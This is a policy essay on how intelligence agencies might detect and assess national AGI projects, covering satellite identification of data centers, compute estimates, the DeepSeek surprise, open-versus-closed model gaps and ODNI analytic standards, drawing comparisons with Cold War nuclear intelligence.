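Finding a site often begins with a rumor or a news report. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then recognized the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

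The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). This almost exactly matched the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch thinks its estimates of the power available to the computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. But it once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

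These methods also work in China, at least for a site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the compute at the largest American site. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* concludes that one of the site's buildings is running, based in part on colored traces left by moving fans in an August 2026 satellite image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish.

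Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably reveal facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer, who published a program in 2025 that classifies buildings as data centers or something else. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

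Four misses are too few to establish a limit, and they provide no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also give a physical reason to expect detectability to change at about this size. A 10 MW data center can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks odd. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits into a 12-meter container.

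Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognizing them in a test. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, of which 100 are data centers, and a program recognizes all 100 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The program will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so analysts will have to check about eleven buildings for each data center they find.

The 10 MW figure corresponds to different amounts of compute in different countries. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 MW, but at the ratio of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, they would need about 8.5 MW. A Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips would therefore be easier to spot than one with the same compute that used smuggled Nvidia chips.

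### Would anyone find a large hidden site?

There is a good case that someone would notice a large secret AGI project. Epoch found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. A secret site of that size would need hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of makers, and thousands of people to build, supply and run it, any of whom might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as separate ways to find hidden data centers, each of which might work when the others fail, and consider satellite images a less robust supplement.

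Agencies can also combine weak clues. A factory with too much cooling equipment might have an innocent explanation, but it deserves a closer look if it also draws a constant 50 MW and has hired network engineers. Having several sources doesn't guarantee success, though. American officials had several weak clues about Israel's reactor at Dimona but failed to put them together.

However, most of these clues depend on the owner not trying to hide. A government could put the chips in an existing factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling, much as North Korea put centrifuges into an old building at Yongbyon. Epoch acknowledges that even without a disguise, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

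Electricity records alone don't identify a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably missed many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. A project could avoid the grid by generating its own power, and a foreign utility probably wouldn't share its records with the CIA.

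Other sensors have similar problems. The chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, but only inside the building, so outsiders can't intercept it without getting in. Instruments can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even those underground, but someone has to place the instruments near the site. They can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

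Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They concede that researchers have hardly studied concealment. Their estimate seems plausible, but a secret gigawatt site seems much less likely.

How much a site of that size could achieve depends on how much compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, and their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. The time a cluster needs to reach such a limit is

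T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40 percent of that, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach 10^25 operations in about 15 days but would need four years to reach 10^27. A cluster of 100,000 would need about five months.

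A hidden project would still have far less compute than the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as the largest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's range. If AGI takes as much compute as the leading companies can gather, a small secret site won't produce it first. An agency could be fairly confident of finding a site with that much compute, but much less confident of finding one that only needs to repeat what those companies have already done.

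### A data center can change its purpose overnight

A government that wants AGI might not bother to hide its data centers, since it can hide what they are used for. According to Epoch, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to run its models for customers. Moving the customer half to research would have roughly doubled its research compute without any new chips or buildings. Customers might have noticed the change, but satellite images would have shown the same buildings with the same fans running.

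Nuclear facilities are dual-use too, but what they make is physical. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and check whether any is missing. The record of what a data center has computed is in the owner's files. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that outsiders can learn the broad outlines of another state's investment in compute and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what it computes without its cooperation. They propose devices that would check this inside data centers, as do Baker and colleagues, but many of these devices don't exist yet, and a hostile government would have to let someone install them.

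An AGI project may not have its own data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Chinese companies can rent too. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips outside China, with some restrictions. Epoch's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's compute excludes this rented compute, so it isn't an upper bound on how much a Chinese developer can use.

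Renting might make some projects easier to track, however. A developer that rents chips from an American company has to provide a name and a means of payment, and its usage pattern is visible to that company. Soviet uranium plants did not have to reveal such information to American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar, which would require cloud companies to find out who is renting. Such a scheme would be less useful against a government willing to rent through a series of shell companies, much as Iraq bought aluminum tubes through intermediaries.

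### Better methods and stolen models

Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Suppose a system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. In a little over three years, a site with 10,000 would be enough, and a site that size could be small enough to escape a satellite search. Better chips add to the problem by fitting more compute into the same building. An agency that set its detection limit by today's models would have to keep lowering it.

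Outsiders would also struggle to notice the discoveries that cause the fall. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett examined the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less than 8 H100-equivalents of compute. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size, which are too small to have distinctive power use or cooling. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so pushing past the frontier still requires large tests. These are easier to detect, though an agency might mistake them for ordinary commercial work.

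Stealing a trained model would let a project skip most of the stages that might leave traces. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, circulated in the White House, which warned that Chinese spies could penetrate any of the new American data centers. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets information about the bomb, but they still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A stolen model is already finished, and running it usually takes far fewer chips than training it did.

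Theft is also hard to detect by checking what is missing, because the owner still has the original. Any evidence the thief left would be on the victim's network, so American agencies might learn more about such a project by investigating break-ins at American companies than by photographing sites abroad.

A developer can also train one model at several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, although they chose the assumption to be pessimistic and don't claim to have shown it. Ten sites of 8 MW would each fall below Clymer's 10 MW limit but together provide the compute of an 80 MW site. However, more sites give an agency more chances to find one. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of finding each site, it would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. But after finding one small data center, it might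 have no idea that nine others belonged to the same project.

### Private companies tell outsiders a great deal

OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, whereas no Soviet official published the power consumption of the plutonium works. Epoch finds chip counts in builders' annual reports, locations in applications for pollution permits and construction news in Elon Musk's posts on social media. Companies announce these things to attract investors, customers and new staff. They also sell access to their models, so a foreign agency can test one for a few dollars, which it could never do with another country's bomb.

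Published research is probably the biggest advantage that AGI trackers have over nuclear analysts, but it depends on the companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training method and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on how performance grows with scale in 2022. It calls on AI companies to return to that openness. If they publish less each year, analysts will have to interpret what the companies leave out, most of which will be withheld for commercial reasons.

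Permits and financial reports are much easier to find in the United States than in China, so an outside observer can track American AGI projects better than Chinese ones, although the CIA is more interested in the Chinese ones. A company that publishes how it trained a model can also make foreign projects harder to find, because competitors can use the information to train with less compute and keep their projects smaller.

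### Why there is no test explosion

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and one in the atmosphere also scatters debris that winds carry across borders. Training an AI model ends when a computer saves a file, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has finished. The cooling fans may slow down for a while, but they also do that when a cluster needs repairs or the owner starts a different job.

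A test explosion also shows fairly clearly that a country can make a nuclear explosive, although people may argue about the size of the bomb, and sometimes about whether a distant flash was a bomb at all. There is no agreed test for AGI, and a model may surpass experts at mathematics while failing at work that an office assistant finds easy.

Even a test result can be hard to interpret, because the score can depend on the software in which developers run the model. That software manages, for example, what information the model can see as it works. The same model might solve 60 percent of a set of puzzles with one setup and nearly all of them with another.

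Suppose American intelligence learned that a secret Chinese model had solved 60 percent of the puzzles. Without knowing the test setup, analysts couldn't tell whether the model was far from solving the rest or needed only better software around it. If they learned that it had solved nearly all of them, they would still have to decide whether a system that solves these puzzles can do most of the work people do. A stolen test result would be valuable, but it would be weaker evidence of AGI than radioactive dust on a filter is of a nuclear test.

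Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from developers or leaks. A developer can use a model internally without selling it, and Scher notes that the leading companies are already trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. A company or government with strong reasons for secrecy could use such a model for months to do research or write better training software without publishing anything.

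A model's release date is a poor substitute for the date of a nuclear test, because it shows when the developer decided to sell the model, which may be long after the model began to work. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers would probably reveal it only by using it, perhaps through a series of unexplained discoveries or unusually skilled cyberattacks. By then an intelligence agency would be working out when the model had been finished, and might still not know whether to call it AGI.

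## Has foreign AI progress already been misjudged?

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had surprised them. The company released a model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had built from V3 and trained to reason step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, another reasoning model, which OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app quickly became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries.

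### What anyone could have read about DeepSeek

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece from early 2025, argues that analysts who knew where to look could have seen signs of DeepSeek's progress. Chinese news outlets had published glowing profiles of the company since its founding in 2023, reporting that it was pursuing AGI and had a "massive" office of 1,950 square meters. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had written several times about its abilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Analysts could also have started from Chinese policy, since DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, ran the country's largest "computing voucher" program, which repaid AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for computing.

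Most of these clues look more informative in hindsight. An office of that size is ordinary for a technology company, Hangzhou has Alibaba and many smaller firms, and plenty of startups get flattering profiles. Testing whether such signs could have singled out DeepSeek would require counting the other Chinese companies that showed them and produced nothing remarkable. The specialists' articles were better evidence because they addressed what DeepSeek could do. V3 was better still, since it came out about a month before R1 and anyone could test it.

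The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek. That may be right, and the CIA's deputy director has conceded that US intelligence did not watch foreign technology well enough in the past. But the agencies' reports are secret, and officials can be surprised for other reasons. Analysts may have written a warning that nobody senior read, much as the 1972 study of a possible Indian test sat on Henry Kissinger's desk. Officials may also have known about the model but not expected the financial markets to react as they did. Historians can judge the failure to find Israel's reactor at Dimona because the government eventually released its own post-mortem, but no such document about DeepSeek is public.

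### How many chips did it use, and what did they cost?

DeepSeek's low costs were as shocking as its model. In its technical report on V3, the company wrote that training had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had adapted from the H100 to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is believable. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, including the work on V3. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds, each chip would have averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is 20 percent of the chip's peak speed of about 2 × 10^15, which a competent developer can manage. But Epoch's estimate probably relies on what DeepSeek disclosed about the model, so the calculation shows only that the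 company's claims are consistent with each other.

DeepSeek's prices are more independent evidence. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares what developers charged for a million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI charged $60 for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. DeepSeek might have been selling at a loss, but Nebius, a cloud company outside China, was offering R1 for $2.40. Nebius had no obvious reason to subsidize a Chinese competitor's model, so R1 was probably cheap to run.

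The $5.6 million covered only the final training of V3. It excluded the price of buying the chips and, according to DeepSeek's report, the cost of earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, while DeepSeek's report described training V3 on 2,048. Both numbers could be right, because a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. People who quoted $5.6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI left out these other expenses, like someone estimating the cost of a bomb from its last load of plutonium without including the reactor.

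Outsiders still disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had and how it got them. Goujon and colleagues note that estimates varied widely and included both H100s, which the United States had barred from China since October 2022, and H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for another year. The mix matters for judging the export controls, because a company that stocked up on H800s while they were legal hadn't evaded the controls and would find its next cluster harder to build.

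### Was this the uranium mistake again?

In 1949 American analysts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came because they trusted an estimate of Soviet uranium. Washington arguably made a similar mistake about chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out, the Commerce Department published rules for rationing advanced AI chips around the world, based partly on the assumption that export controls would hold back China's own chip production. Goujon and colleagues describe American policy swinging within that week from extreme confidence to "creeping self-doubt."

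That supply was less certain than it looked. Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with older equipment. The Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the manufacturer SMIC had raised the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which would double the number of usable chips without new machines. Huawei also had time to stockpile foreign memory chips, because the press reported the planned restrictions six months before they took effect.

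Estimates of what a developer could do with its chips were unreliable too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5 after about 4.2 × 10^24 operations of training. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released five months earlier, scored almost the same, 147.4, after about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 120 times as many. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other people's methods. But even if the ratio were only 20, an analyst who predicted V3.2's ability from its compute would have badly underestimated it.

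There are also good arguments against the comparison. The CIA's predicted date for the Soviet bomb was off by almost four years, whereas R1 contradicted no official forecast that has been made public. R1 also followed an American model without overtaking it, and the controls were meant to keep a lead. DeepSeek itself says the chip shortage is a serious obstacle. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips in mid-2026, but they had adapted to the shortage, and doing so used engineers' time among other resources. Goujon and colleagues think better methods make compute more valuable and don't replace it, because American companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

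DeepSeek also had help that counting its chips would not reveal. Once OpenAI had shown that this kind of training worked, other developers knew it was worth trying, just as the Soviets knew after 1945 that a bomb would explode. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which here means training on the answers of OpenAI's models. Google and Anthropic have made similar accusations against Chinese developers, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China.

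Part of the public debate therefore repeated the uranium mistake by treating a real shortage as a guarantee of a long lead. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether their analysts did the same. People who concluded after R1 that chips no longer mattered were also wrong, because a country with few chips may match a model but be unable to run many copies of it.

### The "dark pool" of Chinese compute

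In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public reports suggested. The Star reprinted the story as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). China's industry ministry had announced 1,882 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI computing power. That was more than 6,000 times the total for Chinese machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

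The ministry's announcement is the only new observation, and the ratio depends on what people compare it with. The Top500 measures high-precision calculations, while AI chips mostly use lower precision, which lets them do many more operations per second. The Star reports that 1,882 exaflops would fall to between 120 and 230 by the ranking's standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700. The lower ratio still doesn't measure hidden compute, because Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines and the Top500 was never a survey of AI data centers.

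Estimates of China's AI chips offer a better comparison. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million H100s. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, so the official figure is less than twice the outside estimate. This assumes that the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as an earlier national total did. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives that total as 788 exaflops in June 2025.

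Outside estimates differ from one another by more than that. In November 2025 Tao, citing Epoch, put China's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 15 percent, but Epoch's later count of chips by owner puts it at just over 5 percent. The two figures probably measure different things, in which case the difference doesn't mean that China lost two-thirds of its share.

China's computing capacity was not especially secret either. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, shows that a Chinese state think tank was already publishing a national total in 2021. The total was then 135 exaflops, by a broader measure that included ordinary servers.

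A national chip total is also a poor guide to how much computing one project could use. According to ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*, China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but many were deployed so poorly that the country had a surplus of low-quality computing and a shortage of high-quality computing. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* describes chips sitting idle in remote provinces because local governments wouldn't give them up.

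However, China may be getting better at combining chips into large clusters. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon showed the country's first domestically made cluster of 100,000 AI processors at a Shanghai conference in July. The display doesn't prove that a full cluster is running anywhere, and a Chinese processor may be much less powerful than an H100. But Sugon's display is a reason not to assume that China's chips will stay scattered.

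### A bunker or a data center?

In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a construction site southwest of Beijing that some people call Beijing Military City. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. According to AsiaNews's (2025) summary of the newspaper's account, large-scale work began in mid-2024 with deep holes that military experts took to be for bunkers. About 100 cranes were at work, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Visitors found closed hiking trails, a checkpoint and signs forbidding drones and photographs.

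The site's purpose is inferred from those observations. Taiwan News quotes Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, who saw "several possible underground facilities" and wanted more information. A former intelligence official thought the complex would replace China's main wartime command center in the Western Hills.

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a command center would be an excellent disguise for a huge AI data center. The site's official purpose would explain the guards, much of the construction is underground, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly hide the heat. He also thinks AGI developers would want all their chips in one place, because sending data between distant sites slows training.

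Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that a government with a secret AGI program would try to hide the evidence. American agencies reasoned in much the same way about Iraq in 2002. His other points are weak evidence of an AGI program, because a command center would also need guards, tunnels and a lot of land.

The comparison of sizes is also misleading. Webster compares the 1,500 acres with 92 acres for the data center that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. That smaller figure is the floor space of the planned buildings, about four million square feet. The whole site covers about 2,250 acres, so it is larger than the complex near Beijing.

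Better evidence would be something a command center doesn't need, such as a power supply of hundreds of megawatts or deliveries of chips and cooling equipment. Satellites might also detect a rise in the lake's surface temperature if its water were carrying off that much heat. Until somebody finds such evidence, a command center is the simpler explanation. A government that already has large commercial data centers could also use those for secret work instead of excavating a new site.

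### Would Beijing want a secret AGI project?

Webster's idea also depends on China's leaders wanting AGI badly enough to build it in secret. Lohn warns against projecting America's fixation on the most advanced models onto China. He thinks American companies are racing to build AGI, while China is trying to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. He points out that by April 2026 China had not bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. A government in a desperate race would probably have bought them, although it might have held back for fear of depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

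Jamestown Foundation (2025) takes the opposite view, that Beijing has made AGI a critical goal of state planning and is pursuing it alongside wide use of AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer cites local governments that have announced AGI programs. The skeptic answers that the industry ministry offered money for "AGI" projects with data centers of just 1,024 chips, and listed AGI with the metaverse.

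The small budgets are better evidence than the slogans, but only about that ministry's projects, not about work at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chinese researchers also use the term for very different work. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes an institute, founded in November 2022 by a group of AGI researchers, whose mission is to build a "large-scale social simulator" with Wuhan as its test bed. Nothing suggests that this is close to AGI, but someone who watched only for large language models might overlook it, as analysts looking for centrifuges overlooked Iraq's electromagnets.

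### How far behind are the models that anyone can test?

Since DeepSeek's surprise, several groups have measured the gap more carefully. They mostly compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to how far China is behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as an open model's release date minus the date a closed model first reached the same score.

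Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. One of these simulations involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

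| Test | What researchers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis index, used by yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture test | Open and closed models | About 7 months |

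Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the test. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up at hacking. On Epoch's index, the gap grew from three months to four. AISI also found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse in the main simulated attack than a Claude model released seven months earlier, so not every leading Chinese model falls within the range of four to seven months.

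The lag in months is less certain than it looks. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts K2.6 at least five months behind. But Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, a much stronger model that OpenAI had released in March.

The tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. A gap of four months on public benchmarks could then be closer to eight. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

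In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that the newer models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic so much money, whereas "no one" had used R1 for economically valuable work. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but the comparison suggests that the models that caused less alarm were the more useful ones.

### What a released model leaves out

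All these gaps measure how long open models took to match closed ones, so they can't show how long the next step will take. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, they may follow closely for years without being able to take the lead, since a leader has no better model to learn from.

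The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Lohn pointed out in April that outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. American agencies would have the same problem with a Chinese model that its developer kept private. Both countries may have better models than the public can see, and nobody can calculate the real gap without knowing how much better each country's unreleased models are.

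Chinese companies have released many of their best models, but they could stop. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Beijing decides that strong models are too dangerous to give away and shares them only with important organizations. The measured gap would then grow, just as it would if Chinese developers were really falling behind. An analyst who relied on the monthly gap could then report that China was slowing down when it had instead begun to hide its progress.

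## How should agencies track AGI projects if they take this record seriously?

Public test scores may not stay a useful guide, so an agency should separately judge a project's inputs, its capability, its leaders' intentions and its timing. Nuclear analysts were often right about one of these and wrong about another. The table illustrates this approach with invented figures for an imaginary Chinese company.

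| Subject | What analysts might write | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A 70 percent chance that the company can use between 150,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents | Its known sites draw too little power for that many chips |
| Capability | A 60 percent chance that it has a private model clearly better than its public ones | Its own engineers still rely on the public models |
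| Intention | A 50 percent chance that its leaders would put AGI ahead of profitable products | They move chips from research to paying customers |
| Timing | A 25 percent chance that AI will do most of the company's research by the end of 2028 | It keeps hiring people to do that research |

The last row names a particular event because a forecast of "AGI by 2028" might never turn out clearly right or wrong.

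A separate judgment on inputs would have required analysts in 1947 to reconcile their two Soviet uranium figures, or admit that they couldn't, before setting a date for a Soviet bomb. Agencies should also give each judgment its own date and list the events that should reopen it, such as the change of government in India in 1998.

### Probabilities, dissent and signs chosen in advance

After the September 11 attacks and the errors about Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required regular reviews of the agencies' reports. The rules for analysts first appeared in 2007, and the current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It assigns a range to each expression of probability. For example, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55 and "likely" 55 to 80. Analysts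 may not give a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The 2007 estimate on Iran had combined the two when it stated with low confidence that Iran had probably imported fissile material.

These ranges are still wide. A leader might treat a 20 percent chance of a hidden AGI project very differently from a 45 percent chance, but both count as "unlikely." *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a history by former ODNI evaluator Marchio, describes an argument that has continued since the 1970s between people who fear that numbers give a false impression of precision and people who think that words are too vague. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numbers in 1976, but the directive did not include a numerical scale until 2015.

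Numerical probabilities seem the better choice because someone can check them later, though they don't make analysts better at judging probability. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) summarizes Jeffrey Friedman's survey of about 1,900 security officials. Statements the officials thought 90 percent likely were true only about 60 percent of the time, and the officials were especially prone to false positives. An AGI analyst who feels 90 percent sure should probably report a lower number until a record of past forecasts shows that such confidence is justified.

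ODNI also requires that significant disagreements between agencies reach the people who use the estimate. But leaders may not read a whole estimate, as Bush didn't with the one on Iraq in 2002, so a dissent should appear on the first page beside the majority's judgment, with the evidence they disagree about. Appointing someone to argue the other side is a weaker safeguard. According to Marchio, the CIA created a unit for this, the Red Cell, a few days after the September 11 attacks. That was more than a year before the Iraq estimate, which was still wrong. The most useful objections to the claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes came from the Energy Department, whose experts had studied the tubes.

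The directive tells analysts to name signs that would change their judgments. For a hidden AGI project, these might be chip deliveries or a steady power supply. Before a search, analysts could write down how far they will lower their estimate if they find neither within six months. The list should stay secret and include some signs that are hard to hide, because an American photograph showed India what to conceal.

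Technical experts should help choose these signs and then work with the people who collect the information. A chip engineer might know which networking equipment distinguishes a training cluster from a site that only serves customers, and a collector might know which supplier's records would show it.

Large programs to link analysis with collection can fail, however. In the 1970s William Colby, then director of central intelligence, had officials draw up key questions, plan how to answer each one, and report what the work had cost. An internal review claimed the agencies had satisfactorily answered about two-thirds of the questions for 1975, but it relied partly on the subjective ratings of the officers in charge. The workload overwhelmed the officers, and by July 1976 they wanted the evaluation process "interred with a stake through its heart." A small team for each important AGI project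 would probably last longer.

### Have the standards improved estimates?

ODNI's evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, writes that the grades have steadily improved, citing a 2011 article. The improvement suggests that analysts learned to write the kind of report evaluators wanted. It doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate, because an evaluator reading a new report can't know whether its forecasts will come true.

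Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether different people would give the same report similar grades. They believed this was the first experimental test of the standards. They had 41 postgraduate students grade 27 reports on invented reasoning problems, using a simplified version of ODNI's scale. The students agreed poorly, scoring 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A second group of students, who first practiced grading a report together, scored 0.61 on the ten reports that had three graders. Their grades were also closer to those of experienced evaluators.

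The effect of the training is less certain than those two figures suggest. In both experiments, the margin of error was so wide that the true agreement could have been zero. For the second experiment, the researchers chose the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first, and agreement on these would probably have risen somewhat even without training. The students who graded each report had also practiced together, so they may have picked up one another's opinions. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether reports with better reasoning are more accurate.

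Many of the formal methods that analysts learn, such as techniques for comparing hypotheses, also have little evidence to support them. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 techniques from an official handbook. Researchers had studied six, three of them credibly, and only one had consistently proved effective.

The standards may still be useful despite Stephen Coulthart's review and these experiments, because clear writing about sources and assumptions makes a mistake easier to find, even if it doesn't prevent one. But there is better evidence for checking forecasts against what happened. American estimates of which countries wanted the bomb improved greatly after the agencies reviewed their mistakes of the late 1950s. Analysts tracking AGI could get similar feedback by also forecasting things they can check within a year, such as how many AI chips Huawei will make or whether a particular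 data center will open. A poor record on those questions would be a warning, though a good one wouldn't prove that the analysts can predict when AGI will be built. ODNI may struggle to run such a program because its evaluation office has lost much of its staff since 2005, according to Marchio.

### What a single clue is worth

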